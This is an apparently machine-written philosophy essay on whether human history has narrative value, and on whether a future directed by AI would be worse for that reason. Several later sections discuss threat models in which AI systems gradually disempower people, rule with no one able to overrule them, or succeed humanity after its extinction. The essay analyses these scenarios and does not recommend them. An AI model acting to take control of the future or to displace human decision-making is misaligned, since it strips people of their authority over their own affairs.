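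Dean thinks de Bres is too modest, because people want meaning in their lives for its own sake, not only for what it leads to. Dean's alternative keeps the requirement of truth and adds subjective and objective conditions. On this account, any intelligible life has a meaning, including Hitler's, but for a life to be meaningful the person must also endorse it. Dean's account is harder to extend to humanity than de Bres's, since it brings back the question of whether humanity can endorse anything.

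One way to argue that the plot reflects the history itself is to show how far the facts limit it. White came to accept some limits. According to the York Historian, he suggested in a later essay that a historian could try to tell the Third Reich as a comedy, but that the events would overwhelmingly disprove it. Similarly, nobody can truthfully tell the last two centuries as a story in which ever more children die young, or in which slavery was a minor inconvenience. *Stories About History* accepts White's point that historians have to interpret but finds his more relativistic conclusions unjustified. *Knowledge and Narrative* emphasises the thesis that gives a work of history its unity. "Industry freed people from famine" is such a thesis, and a critic can dispute it by pointing to famines during which railways carried grain away.

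The facts can rule out many plots, then, but they don't leave just one. One response is to count only what all good tellings have in common. Suppose the link between Haber's chemistry and today's harvests has a value of +3 in the progress telling and +1 in the tragic one, while the link between coal and warming has a value of −1 in the first and −5 in the second. The totals are +2 and −4, but in both tellings the first link makes the history better and the second makes it worse. On this approach, there would be no answer to whether human history is a story of progress or a tragedy. But if the engineers' use of the record counted as a gain in every good telling of the granary case, the history in which they read it would be better, whoever told it.

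The difficulty is saying which tellings are good. A truthful history of the cotton pickers might never mention Haber, so every good telling may *include* very few of the same events. It seems more sensible to ask what no good telling could deny, such as that the fertiliser fed people or that the engineers learned from the record. Relationists value connections like these, which would exist even if nobody told a story about them. Good tellings can differ in genre, in where they stop and in whether the ending feels settled, so this test would exclude those features. It would also exclude humanity's role as protagonist, since a good telling can follow the pickers or the chemists instead.

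## Whom the value of a human story would be good for

Anyone writing a good history of the granaries would have to accept that the engineers learned from the survivors' record. If this connection makes the history better, whom is it better for? For a single life, the answer is easy. In *Well-Being and Time*, Velleman treats a judgment about how good someone's life is as a judgment about that person's welfare, so the woman who mends her marriage benefits from the better story. For a history of ten centuries, we would have to find someone who benefits as she does or claim that the value is of another kind.

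The story could be good for humanity itself, or for the individual people whose work later generations continue or ruin. Its value could also be impersonal, so that the history is better without being better for anyone. Which view is right affects how much living people might have to give up for the sake of the story.

### Humanity as the beneficiary

Cases in which people make sacrifices and society progresses as a result give us a reason to look for a beneficiary larger than a person. *How Group Lives Go Well* (2025) points out that theories of individual well-being struggle with these cases. The people who made the sacrifices are worse off, but perhaps the group's life has gone well.

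Wiland (2022), in *What Is Group Well-Being?*, distinguishes four views:

- Groups have no well-being, and only their members do.
- A group's well-being is a mathematical function of its members' well-being.
- A group's well-being depends partly on how its members fare and partly on something else, such as success in its mission.
- A group's well-being has nothing directly to do with how its members fare. A firm might do well simply by making a lot of widgets.

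Wiland thinks that different views may be right for different groups. L. W. Sumner, whom Wiland quotes, holds that groups "have no interests to be promoted beyond those of individuals". If Sumner is right, to call a history good for humanity is only to describe how individual people fared in it.

Averaging the welfare figures or giving later centuries more weight wouldn't help, because the figures are the same whether people in the ninth century have food because of the record or because of the weather. A plot can be good for humanity as such only if humanity's well-being depends on something besides how people fare.

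Success in a mission can't be what is good for humanity, because humanity as a whole has never adopted one. Survival might be good for it instead. Kaczmarek and Beard say in *Do We Owe the Past a Future?* that Finneron-Burns thinks benefiting humanity would have to mean extending its lifespan. But then one human being who lived for two billion years would be better for humanity than six billion people living over the next five thousand years. Kaczmarek and Beard prefer Johann Frick's richer idea that humanity has final value, or value in itself, which includes its traditions, its sense of history and the relationships between parents and children. However, something can be valuable in itself, as perhaps a cathedral is, without anything being good *for* it.

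*The Group Well-Being of an Animal Species* offers a more promising idea, defining a species' common good as what benefits its members considered as part of the species. This includes structures such as social organisation, insofar as they support the members' welfare. An archive that carries warnings from one century to the next could be such a structure, so this view may favour the history in which the engineers read the record. But an archive would be just as valuable on this view if people only ever used it to repeat what had always worked, so the view gives us a reason to value inheritance but no special reason to value redemption.

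Many philosophers also think that only conscious beings can be well or badly off. *Group well-being and the consciousness requirement* argues against accepting this requirement in its current form, and *The Good Life & Group Agents* (2025) argues that group agents made up of persons have well-being. The second argument supports attributing well-being to a bank or a state more than to humanity, which isn't a group agent. Wiland doubts that a crowd waiting for a shop to open has any well-being of its own, and humanity may be more like the crowd.

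Even if humanity could do well, its members might not benefit, but Wiland argues that members of a group sometimes do. Suppose two college running teams compete for a title, and only the fastest five of each team's seven runners count. Each team's sixth runner finishes in the same time, and both want the same team to win, because one of them grew up supporting the opposing team. Wiland finds it plausible that the one on the winning team still gains something the other doesn't, just by belonging to a team that does well.

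Wiland allows that members may have to care about their group before its success can benefit them. This condition would exclude most people in human history. A weaver who died in 1350 probably never thought of herself as belonging to a humanity that included us, and it is hard to believe that her life went better when smallpox disappeared.

### The people whose projects later generations continue

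In *Future Generations*, O'Neill (1993) argues that later people can benefit or harm us. An eighteenth-century joke assumes the opposite: an old college Fellow grumbles that we are always doing something for posterity, and that he would like to see posterity do something for us. O'Neill rejects this assumption using examples from science, where one generation's success depends on later ones.

If later people can make someone's life go better or worse, they seem to have done both to the Irish mathematician William Rowan Hamilton. In 1843 he discovered quaternions, a kind of four-part number, and he spent much of his remaining twenty-two years on them. By the early twentieth century most physicists had abandoned them for vectors, and in 1937 a popular history of mathematics called its chapter on Hamilton "An Irish Tragedy". Since then, engineers have found quaternions very useful for tracking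 how a spacecraft is turning.

An objection that goes back to Epicurus is that the dead don't exist, so nothing can harm or benefit them. A defender can reply that the person who gains is the living Hamilton, who wanted his discovery to be useful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* similarly bases some of our moral duties to past people on the rights they had while alive, though it denies that these are duties of justice. Velleman would count the gain only in Hamilton's life as a whole, while Kauppinen would count it in his working years too.

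In *The Afterlife*, Scheffler (2012) argues that people depend on later generations far more than they realise. In one of his thought experiments, you live a normal lifespan but know that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after your death. In another, taken from a novel by P. D. James, everyone has become infertile. Nobody dies early, but no one else will be born. Scheffler thinks that many activities would then seem less worthwhile. Cancer researchers would lose heart, and so might people working on political reform, art or scholarship. Yet the same researchers work happily today on cures they don't expect to live to see.

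Scheffler argues that this is more than a fact about morale. He imagines a drug that would make people in the infertile world believe, falsely, that humanity will continue. He thinks they wouldn't consider the drug just as good as a real future. So they must think that the value of what they do depends on whether later people will actually exist. Scheffler admits that they could be mistaken, and he is unsure about intellectual work. Relief from severe pain would matter as much as ever, and friendship would probably still matter a great deal.

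If Scheffler is right, ordinary lives get some of their value from people who aren't born yet, but this doesn't require human history to have much of a plot. A cancer researcher needs successors who finish the work, while a monk who copies prayers needs only successors who go on praying. Knutzen points out that, on Scheffler's account, culture could just as well stay the same indefinitely. The account can explain why the falling history seems bad, since people in it lose things their ancestors wanted to preserve, but it gives no general reason to prefer a history in which things improve.

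Kaczmarek and Beard think that past people's sacrifices can also create duties. In their main example, Michael gives a stranger called Jeff part of his liver, which shortens Michael's life by ten years. Jeff then drinks heavily and dies of cirrhosis four months later. They think Jeff wrongs Michael by wasting the sacrifice. In *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* (2019), they apply this to humanity, arguing that even if everyone alive agreed to bring about human extinction, doing so would wrong the forebears who gave up "life, limb and livelihood" for posterity.

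Finneron-Burns replies in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* (2021) that it is unclear what counts as realising the benefits of a sacrifice. Finneron-Burns also denies that we could betray our forebears' trust, because we never agreed to anything with them. If I give my neighbours a million dollars, hoping they will start a college fund for their children, they don't betray me by renovating their kitchen. Kaczmarek and Beard answer that the neighbours do go against a reason my gift gave them, but may be justified, since giving up the kitchen would be a sacrifice of their own. They add that a sacrifice can be more or less worthwhile, so we never reach a point where we have done enough to redeem it.

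This seems a reasonable account of deliberate sacrifices, but much of the suffering in human history wasn't a sacrifice. The famine's survivors may have gone without food to pay for a record that would help later builders, but the people who starved didn't do so to make granaries safer, and enslaved people didn't pick cotton to make later generations rich. Kaczmarek and Beard's argument implies no duty to make such suffering worthwhile, although people often hope the human story will redeem it.

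Past projects can also be bad. A conqueror may have given up his health for an empire that he hoped would last a thousand years, and it is hard to believe that his subjects' descendants wrong him by becoming free. If only worthwhile projects count, the human story is a little good for each of many separate people, and we don't need to suppose that it is also good for humanity.

### Better, but not for anyone

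Some philosophers hold that nothing can be worse unless it is worse for someone. If they are right, narrative value can't be impersonal, and when every person is as well off in one history as in another, neither history can be better, whatever their plots.

The standard reply appeals to Derek Parfit's non-identity problem. Suppose a government can ration a scarce mineral or use it all up. The choice affects where people work, whom they meet and when they have children, so two centuries later, entirely different people would exist under each policy. If it uses up the mineral, the later people are poorer than the others would have been. But their lives are worth living, and under rationing they would never have existed. So using up the mineral isn't worse for any of them, but most people still think the outcome is worse.

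According to *Duties to Future Generations*, one reason to doubt that we have obligations to future people is that their existence depends on us. Carter (2001), in *Can We Harm Future People?*, notes that the non-identity argument seems to count against Aristotelian and rights-based theories too, so it is hard to avoid by changing one's moral theory.

Even if Parfit's case refutes the principle, it doesn't establish narrative value. The people who live without the mineral have less welfare than the people who would have lived with it. A critic can therefore adopt a weaker principle, that one outcome is worse than another only if the people in it, whoever they are, fare worse. This principle gives the intuitive answer about the mineral and still implies that any two histories that total 55 are equally good.

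The non-identity problem makes it harder to say that a long plot is good for particular people. Kahane, in *History and Persons*, applies the problem to the past, where even a small change would have altered who was born afterwards. If the granaries of the second century had held, couples would have had different children, and the ninth-century engineers would never have existed. Kahane argues that calling one course of history better than another can be understood in two opposing ways. Someone who cares only about how well people fare, whoever they are, may wish the famine had never happened, while someone attached to the engineers and their descendants has a reason to be glad it did.

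We supposed earlier that the same people live in both the rising and the falling history. In reality, histories that differed so much would soon contain different people. A better plot could then be better for those who were alive before the histories diverged, but not for anyone born long afterwards. If it is better in any other way, that value must be impersonal.

Knutzen accepts that a history can have impersonal value but considers a serious objection. Suppose people stand in a long chain holding lights that form a beautiful pattern when seen from space, but nobody will ever see it and the people holding the lights get nothing from it. This seems pointless, and an impersonally valuable history might be just as pointless. Knutzen replies that science differs from the lights because it pursues something of real value, achieves it collectively and gives meaning to the lives of those who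 take part.

However, the meaning that science gives to individual lives is good for those individuals, so it can't also be the impersonal value. The value of understanding nature may be impersonal, but people could reach the same understanding by starting from scratch. To establish narrative value, Knutzen must also claim that finishing an existing project is better than achieving the same thing afresh. The case of the burned record suggested that this claim is most plausible where somebody cared about the project.

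### Counting one success twice

Suppose ten generations work on a map of the stars. Each generation has a welfare level of 10, including 1 that comes from being part of a joint effort with earlier or later astronomers. In a second history, every generation throws away the old charts and starts again, so each has a level of 9. Total welfare is 100 in the first history and 90 in the second.

Someone who believes in the human story may want to add a bonus of 10 to the first history because its generations are connected. The gap would then grow from 10 to 20. But the connections already account for the original gap of 10, so the bonus counts them twice unless they also have some value that isn't included in the astronomers' welfare.

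To test whether the connections have value beyond what they do for anybody, we can give the people in the second history better food until they also reach a welfare level of 10. Both histories now total 100, and the first total already includes everything the connections do for anybody. A person who still prefers the first history can claim a bonus for it, but they need to say what the bonus is for. Its size should depend on the strength of this remaining preference, because the original preference was partly about the astronomers' welfare.

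Velleman similarly warns that, in judging a single life, we shouldn't add the value of a means to the value of its end, because then we would have to pursue our ends "as circuitously as possible" to gain more value. The same mistake would imply that a civilisation could improve its history by losing a cure and fighting three wars to recover it. Velleman's own answer is that the lesson learned from a misfortune changes what the misfortune means. This works for a life because the life belongs to someone, but it doesn't explain why a history should have extra value when its members have already received their share.

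A similar problem arises if we count humanity's well-being alongside its members'. Wiland imagines an academic department with a well-being of 500. One member makes a discovery, which raises her well-being from 50 to 60 and the department's from 500 to 510. The department's success then benefits her a little, raising her well-being to about 60.1, which benefits the department again. Wiland shows that these effects soon shrink towards zero, so nobody's well-being becomes infinite. But if we add her gain to the department's, a discovery that raises her well-being by about 10 counts as a total gain of about 20. We would double-count in the same way if we added the engineers' success to their own welfare and then to humanity's.

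### How much welfare a better plot is worth

If the plot is good for humanity the way making widgets is good for a firm, the plot could get better while everyone's life gets worse. Rulers have often asked people to suffer for the greatness of a nation, and someone could make the same demand in the name of humanity. Wiland thinks the well-being of a group and that of its members are most likely to depend on each other when the group exists to look after its members and they identify with it, as in many families and unions. If humanity became a group like that, a plot that required great suffering would probably be bad for humanity as well as for the people who suffered.

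If the value goes to individuals, there is a limit to what the dead can ask of the living. Kaczmarek and Beard say that nobody can oblige another person to make a greater sacrifice than they made themselves. Suppose each of the famine's survivors gave up 2 units of welfare to have the record carved in stone. None of them could then oblige an engineer to give up more than 2 to use it. The engineer's actual duty might be much smaller, because it also depends on what the effort would achieve. The limit is less clear when a million people have each given up 2 for the same project. If their claims can be added together, each generation that honours them could leave an even heavier burden to the next.

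Impersonal value has no such limit. Suppose that the link between the famine and the later granaries is worth 3, and that people could preserve the record only by accepting a total welfare of 53 instead of 55. The history with the link would then be worth 56, so it would be better overall even if everyone was slightly worse off. This resembles the implication about upward trends that Masny found so hard to accept. A defender could avoid it by counting plot only when comparing histories with equal welfare. Knutzen doesn't go that far. Knutzen leaves open how to weigh meaning against welfare, but says that meaning could have some weight even if welfare almost always outweighed it.

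Knutzen's own examples involve a different kind of loss. Humanity might last a long time with little cultural progress, or a shorter time and reach its full potential, with the same average welfare. Say the long future lasts twenty centuries at a welfare level of 10, for a total of 200, and the short one lasts twelve, for a total of 120. The short future has 80 fewer units of welfare, but nobody in it is worse off, since the people who would have lived in the later centuries never exist. Some philosophers object to utilitarian accounts of extinction on the grounds that we have reason to make people happy but not to create happy people, according to Queen's University's summary of a paper by Owen Clifton. Anyone who agrees can choose the short future without thinking they have given up anything important.

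People who do count the missing lives need to know how much finishing humanity's projects is worth. If it is worth 100, the short future is better, by 220 to 200. But Knutzen holds that this value is bounded, because a finished project can't be finished again, whereas welfare can increase without limit. If the long future lasted a thousand centuries instead of twenty, its total would be 10,000, and the extra 100 for the short future would not change the choice.

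## What follows for a future directed by AI

Knutzen hopes humanity will finish projects such as a unified theory of physics, but AI systems might finish them sooner than people could. If the value of the human story lay only in finished projects, a future directed by AI could be the best part of that story. Anyone who thinks such a future would be worse has to hold that it matters who finishes the projects, or who decides which ones to pursue.

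### The argument in premises

The narrative argument against a future directed by AI has four premises:

1. The value of a history depends partly on its plot.
2. Humanity is the protagonist of human history.
3. If AI systems chose the main events of the future, humanity would lose the role of author.
4. Other things equal, a plot is worse if its protagonist loses that role.

It follows that a future directed by AI would be worse than one directed by people, even if welfare were the same in both. The fourth premise is easy to leave out, but the argument needs it because the other premises show only that the plot would change, not that it would change for the worse.

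The forum post *AI does not have to kill humans to end the human future* comes close to this argument. It describes a future in which people live on and institutions still collect signatures and approvals, but people have lost their capacity to judge, take responsibility and shape the future. The post's question is whether the human future would then be over. If "humanity" includes those capacities, as the post suggests it might, this future would lack a protagonist as well as a human author.

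The positions on the human story disagree about the premises. In this table, "open" means that a position doesn't settle the matter.

| Position | 1. Plot matters | 2. Humanity is the protagonist | 3. AI would end its authorship | 4. That makes the plot worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A protagonist must understand its own life | Accepts | Rejects | Open | Open |
| Humanity is, or could become, a group agent | Open | Accepts, once humanity is organised | Accepts, if organised humanity lost control | Open |
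| Shared memory makes humanity a "we" | Open | Accepts, where people share the story | Open | Open |
| A history needs no single protagonist | Accepts | Rejects | Open | Open |
| Narrators supply the plot | Rejects, for the events themselves | Accepts only within a telling | Open | Open |
| Narrative form adds no value | Rejects | Open | Open | Rejects |

No position includes all four premises. A defender of the argument has to combine a view that allows humanity to be a protagonist with the separate claim that plot matters, and then argue for the fourth premise.

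Some work on the long-term future measures value in a way that leaves out plot. *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* (Ord 2023) represents the value of humanity at each moment as a curve and the value of the whole future as the area under it. If the curves for a human-directed future and an AI-directed one both stay at a height of 10 for ten centuries, both areas are 100. We could raise the human-directed curve by counting self-government as good while it lasts, but self-government would then be a good like health or comfort, and its value at each moment wouldn't depend on what came before or after.

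### How people might lose influence and stay rich

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could lose control of the future without any AI system seizing it. They argue that economies, cultures and states now serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy and, less obviously, because these systems need human work. Even a dictator needs police officers who will follow orders. As AI systems replace human workers, both kinds of influence weaken. States that live on oil revenue already show how a government can become less responsive when it doesn't need its citizens' taxes.

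AI could come to direct the future without anyone intending it. A firm that has people check every decision may lose business to one that doesn't, and states face similar pressure from their rivals. Some remedies still leave people with little power. If a state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people can live well, but they depend on a state that no longer needs them.

In the extreme version, which Kulveit and colleagues call absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford land, energy and other necessities. That would be terrible whatever one thinks about plots, so the milder version, relative disempowerment, is a better test of whether plots matter. In this version, people stay wealthy, crime falls and public services improve. Politicians still pass laws, but they ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the current law is. Human culture may flourish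 and still become marginal, as has happened to many Indigenous cultures in North America. Even if nobody's quality of life fell, Kulveit and colleagues would see an enormous loss of human potential, because people could no longer direct resources towards ends they had chosen.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios and points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Progress could be interrupted, since building AI requires working economies and states.

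It also matters to the plot whether people could ever regain their influence. A century of AI rule that people later ended would be one episode in a longer story, and what they learned from it might even redeem it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines surviving humans as permanently disempowered only if they have also lost every realistic means of recovery. An AI system merely doing a job people used to do isn't enough to meet this condition.

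### Four futures with equal welfare

Suppose rising seas force people to rebuild the world's coastal cities inland over five centuries. The move succeeds in each of four possible futures, and welfare is 10 in every century, for a total of 50. These figures include whatever people feel about who is in charge.

If AI is a **tool**, an assembly of citizens decides which cities to move first and what to save from the old ones, while AI systems design the drains and run the cranes. Humanity is as much the author as it would be if it used simpler machines, so the third premise doesn't apply.

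If AI is an **adviser**, the assembly consults it before every decision and, for five centuries, always follows its advice. Agreement alone doesn't show that the assembly has lost authorship, since a patient who always takes a good doctor's advice can still be running her own life. Whether it has depends on what the assembly would have done if the adviser had recommended leaving the poorest cities to flood. The members' votes still matter if they would have refused, but if they would have approved anything, the adviser is really a ruler.

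It also matters whether the advice concerns means or ends. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which studies conversations with AI assistants, holds that an AI that substitutes its own value judgments for a user's risks disempowering the user, even if its intentions are good. In the extreme case, people might become "substrates" through which AI lives. An assembly that asks an AI how to save the old harbours is in a much better position than one that asks it what to want.

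*Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) goes further and argues that letting an AI make a choice, even one it would get right, bypasses the deliberation through which a community decides what it cares about. Even if an AI could predict an election with certainty, its prediction wouldn't replace the vote. This is a good reason for the assembly to hold its own debates, although the paper admits that human judgment can be slow, biased or captured by narrow interests. But the argument is about what gives a decision its authority, so it would apply equally to a new community that has no story yet.

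If AI is a **ruler**, it decides everything and nobody can overrule it. This is the clearest loss of authorship, but much of the plot could survive. The ruler might preserve the old cities' songs and finish their half-built observatories. On Masny's account, the shape of history matters only when it is connected to transmitting and sustaining valuable parts of human culture, such as traditions, works of art, collective endeavours and relations of equality. A ruler that cared about conservation could sustain much of this.

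If AI is a **successor**, the last humans die peacefully after two centuries, and AI systems finish the cities and live in them. Whether total welfare is still equal depends on how much the AI systems' welfare counts. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) represents this choice with a number, λ. If we see AI strictly as a tool, λ is 0 and what AI systems consume for themselves has no value. If we see them as our evolutionary descendants, λ is 1 and their consumption counts in full. With the welfare figures used here, the total is 20 + 30λ, which equals 50 only if λ is 1.

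Someone who sets λ at 1 may also count the successors as part of humanity, as Bostrom's broad definition would allow. Humanity is then still the author. On a narrower definition, humanity, the protagonist, has died out, which is a different objection from its having lost the author's role.

*If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) sets out three positions on human extinction. Equivalence views hold that extinction is bad only if the way it happens is bad. Further-loss views also count the loss of what would have come afterwards, and pro-extinctionist views hold that it would be better if humanity no longer existed. Leaving humanity's story unfinished could be one of the further losses, unless humanity's successors finished it.

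Stories may also make the idea of a successor more attractive than it should be. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit observes that many people who build AI know the arguments that it is dangerous, and that almost everyone wants to be the hero of their own story. Believing that they are creating humanity's worthy heirs would ease the tension between the two, whether or not the belief is true.

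So the narrative argument applies directly only to the ruler, and to an adviser whom nobody would ever refuse.

### Whose proof is it?

It can be hard to say which of these roles an AI system has played. The Navier–Stokes equations, which date from the nineteenth century, describe how fluids move. In 1934 Jean Leray proved that they have solutions in a generalised sense, but nobody knew whether the speed of a flow that starts smoothly can grow without limit in a finite time. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that it can, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

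OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how this happened. Staff heard a rumour that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of mathematical questions, and they set AI agents to work on all the open ones. They told some groups to try to prove that flows stay smooth and others to try to disprove it. After nearly 100 agents settled a related question about fluids without viscosity, staff moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes. They also used an AI tool to collect each group's best ideas and pass them on. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the effort began.

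The agents built on earlier work. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) says the proof follows a strategy closely related to one suggested by Diego Córdoba, Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng. Scientific American reports that Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had taken up Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's approach about a year earlier, with the help of Anthropic's language models. By 15 August, Buckmaster and Alpöge had used it to show that the equations for frictionless fluids break down.

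According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), the resulting dispute is partly about whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools for unpublished work. OpenAI denies that its staff or agents saw the pair's work before its release, but says it can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models.

Journalists credited different parties. Quanta Magazine credited AI in its headline, *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, and mathematicians at OpenAI in the line beneath it. Scientific American credited an artificial intelligence start-up.

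These answers are compatible because each describes a different contribution. Staff chose the question and steered the search, so AI didn't choose this event as a ruler would. But the agents found the proof, so they contributed more than a tool such as a crane does. If Leray wanted people to settle the question, and his theorem helped, then on Kauppinen's account his life went better because of what the agents did 92 years later.

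It is harder to call the proof humanity's achievement, because relatively few people contributed to it, just as relatively few made the decisions that warmed the planet. But it can still be called humanity's in the looser sense in which people make a path by walking it, since generations of mathematicians did most of the work before AI agents completed the proof.

The phrase "AI solved it" does not show that there is a new protagonist either. The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages about Navier–Stokes, far more than anyone could read. *The Hermon Moment* (2026) discusses a similar problem with the records of a group of AI agents that formed an organisation called the Board. Human reporters made the records intelligible by treating the Board as a character that "wanted" and "decided" things. The paper denies that they invented the Board, but argues that their reports gave it the unity of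 a protagonist. A headline such as "AI solved it" may give 10,000 agents the same unity.

### Most of history had no author

The third premise assumes that humanity is the author now, but for most of the past it hardly was. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people in the middle of the fourteenth century, and wages later rose because workers were scarce. Nobody chose either event. Even the things people made, such as languages and markets, were often unplanned. The Scottish philosopher Adam Ferguson wrote in 1767 that nations stumble upon institutions that are "the result of human action, but not the execution of any human design". AI can't take the author's role from humanity if humanity never had it.

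A defender could reply that a plague takes control of events away from people without giving it to anyone else. We would resent a kidnapper more than a snowstorm, even if both kept us indoors for a week. But we resent the kidnapper for taking away our freedom, and would do so whatever the effect on our life stories.

A more promising view is that authorship comes in degrees. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* rates effective human agency from 0 to 1, according to people's practical ability to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise how AI operates. Suppose that on a similar scale for authorship of history, humanity scored 0.1 in 1350, scores 0.3 today and would score 0 under an AI ruler. The fall from 0.3 to 0 would be a modest loss, but the loss would be much greater if an organised humanity could have reached 0.8. On this version of the argument, AI rule would be worse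 mainly because it would stop humanity from gaining more control over its history just as it was learning how to do so.

Ferguson's point also applies to AI. In the scenario that Kulveit and colleagues describe, no AI system needs to choose the main events. Millions of systems could each do what their owners asked and together produce a world that none of them planned. Humanity would have lost its influence without any particular person or system gaining it. Life would be far more comfortable than in the fourteenth century, but history would have about as little of an author as it did then.

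### A protagonist who isn't the author

The fourth premise is also doubtful. Oedipus can't escape the prophecy, but he is still the protagonist of his story. The dockside families in the port city were protagonists even though a distant king made most of the decisions. People under an AI ruler would still fall in love, quarrel and raise children, and a historian could still follow their fortunes.

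This shows that humanity could remain the protagonist, but not that its story would be just as good. If an AI ruler gave people a cure for cancer, centuries of human research might seem as unnecessary as the campaign of Velleman's politician who wins the lottery.

But the campaign does nothing to bring about a lottery win, whereas AI systems learn from what people have written. A cure that drew on earlier research would be more like an election win, at least for the earlier researchers. So the past would be wasted only if AI made no use of it, and an AI ruler could use it very well. The concern for people born later is instead that, like Kauppinen's night janitor, they might live well without achieving much.

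### Purpose in a solved world

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) asks what people would live for in a "solved world", where no practical purpose requires human effort. Hammerton (2024), in a review also titled *Deep Utopia*, explains that Bostrom considers the loss of paid work a fairly shallow problem. A deeper one is that even self-improvement might take no effort. Tiny robots could exercise people's bodies while they slept, and AI could edit new knowledge into their brains.

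In *The path to utopia* (2024), a Clearer Thinking interview, Bostrom suggests that people could give themselves artificial purposes, as golfers do. A golfer can't achieve the goal by carrying the ball to the hole, because the goal includes a rule about how to get it there. Other purposes would be more natural. If your friend wants you to do something yourself, a machine can't do it for you. Some traditions also require people to take part, so robots couldn't keep those traditions alive by performing the rituals. Bostrom adds that something's significance often depends on who did it, why and how. Once people had met their urgent needs, subtler values might matter more, such as honouring ancestors or giving one's life a beautiful shape.

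These purposes would leave people with something to do, but they might add little to the human story. Suppose mathematicians spend a century proving a theorem by themselves although an AI archive already holds a proof. If knowing whether the theorem is true is worth 10, that goal adds 0 under Kauppinen's formula because their work contributes nothing to it. If understanding the theorem through their own efforts is worth 2, and they fully achieve this and deserve success to degree 0.8, that goal adds 1 × 2 × 0.8 = 1.6. If nobody had known the answer, the first goal would have added 1 × 10 × 0.8 = 8.

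Hammerton reports that, on Thaddeus Metz's theory, a meaningful life must actually produce value, which people made redundant by AI couldn't do. Bostrom asks why it wouldn't be enough to be virtuous and to love and appreciate what is good. That may well be enough for a meaningful life, but a humanity that mainly appreciated what AI had done would be more like the story's audience than its author.

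Scott Alexander's *Book Review* of *Deep Utopia* suggests judging a deep utopia by whether someone could write a story about people in it whose lives we would recognise from the outside as happy and meaningful. Alexander isn't sure he could write one. Even sport might become dull if a computer could predict every weightlifter's results from genes and training. His favourite idea, which Bostrom mentions only briefly, is to have zones where utopia is suspended and a climber who falls really dies.

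This is a useful test of whether people can imagine such a future, but a weaker test of whether the future would be good. A century of building drains would also be hard to make into a gripping novel, even though drains improve people's lives.

### AI systems in the cast

The discussion so far has treated humanity and AI as separate. If AI systems belonged to the group the story is about, their choices might count as the group's own. In *Group agency and artificial intelligence*, List (2021) compares AI systems with organised groups such as companies, since both are non-human agents that pursue goals and make a difference to society. List tentatively argues that some AI systems might qualify as responsible agents. If they ever became conscious, there might also be a case for giving them a stronger moral status, but List calls this very hypothetical.

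The comparison doesn't make AI systems members of humanity, any more than being an agent makes a bank a citizen. But people and AI systems might form an agent together. The programme for the University of Oxford workshop *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency* (2025) includes a talk by David Storrs-Fox on whether a mixed human-AI group agent can be blameworthy. Such a group might also remember the human past as its own. An AI system that had learned from human records could perhaps adopt earlier people as predecessors, as immigrants do, if the other members accepted it.

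Suppose a world assembly gives one vote each to 8 billion people and 72 billion AI systems. The assembly could meet the conditions for group agency and be the author of what happens next. But people would have only a tenth of the votes and could be outvoted every time. They would have lost their influence even though the group was still the author, so they would have much the same complaint as before.

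### Complaints that need no story

The mayfly world, where each generation vanishes before the next one hatches, helps to separate narrative complaints from others. If one of these generations lived under an AI ruler that nobody could challenge, its members could object that they weren't free, that they weren't safe because the ruler might turn against them, and that they had no chance to achieve anything. Agatonović (2025) raises the last kind of concern about *Deep Utopia*, since work has traditionally been a means of self-realisation.

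None of these objections involves another generation, so they don't depend on the value of a human story. The same is true of the argument that a prediction can't replace an election, and of most of what Kulveit and colleagues fear. Someone who thinks narrative value is an illusion can still have strong reasons to oppose an AI ruler.

We can isolate the narrative complaint by considering a hypothetical society whose people are free, safe and busy. They can overrule their AI systems at any time, but every year they vote to let AI direct science, industry and the care of old cities. They spend their days on friendships, games and new arts that don't build on earlier ones. They achieve a great deal by their own standards, but no human continues anything that earlier generations left unfinished.

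Someone might still find this future worse than one with equal welfare in which people continued their ancestors' projects. They may be responding to the plot of humanity's story, but then they should feel the same about a future without AI in which people simply lost interest in those projects.
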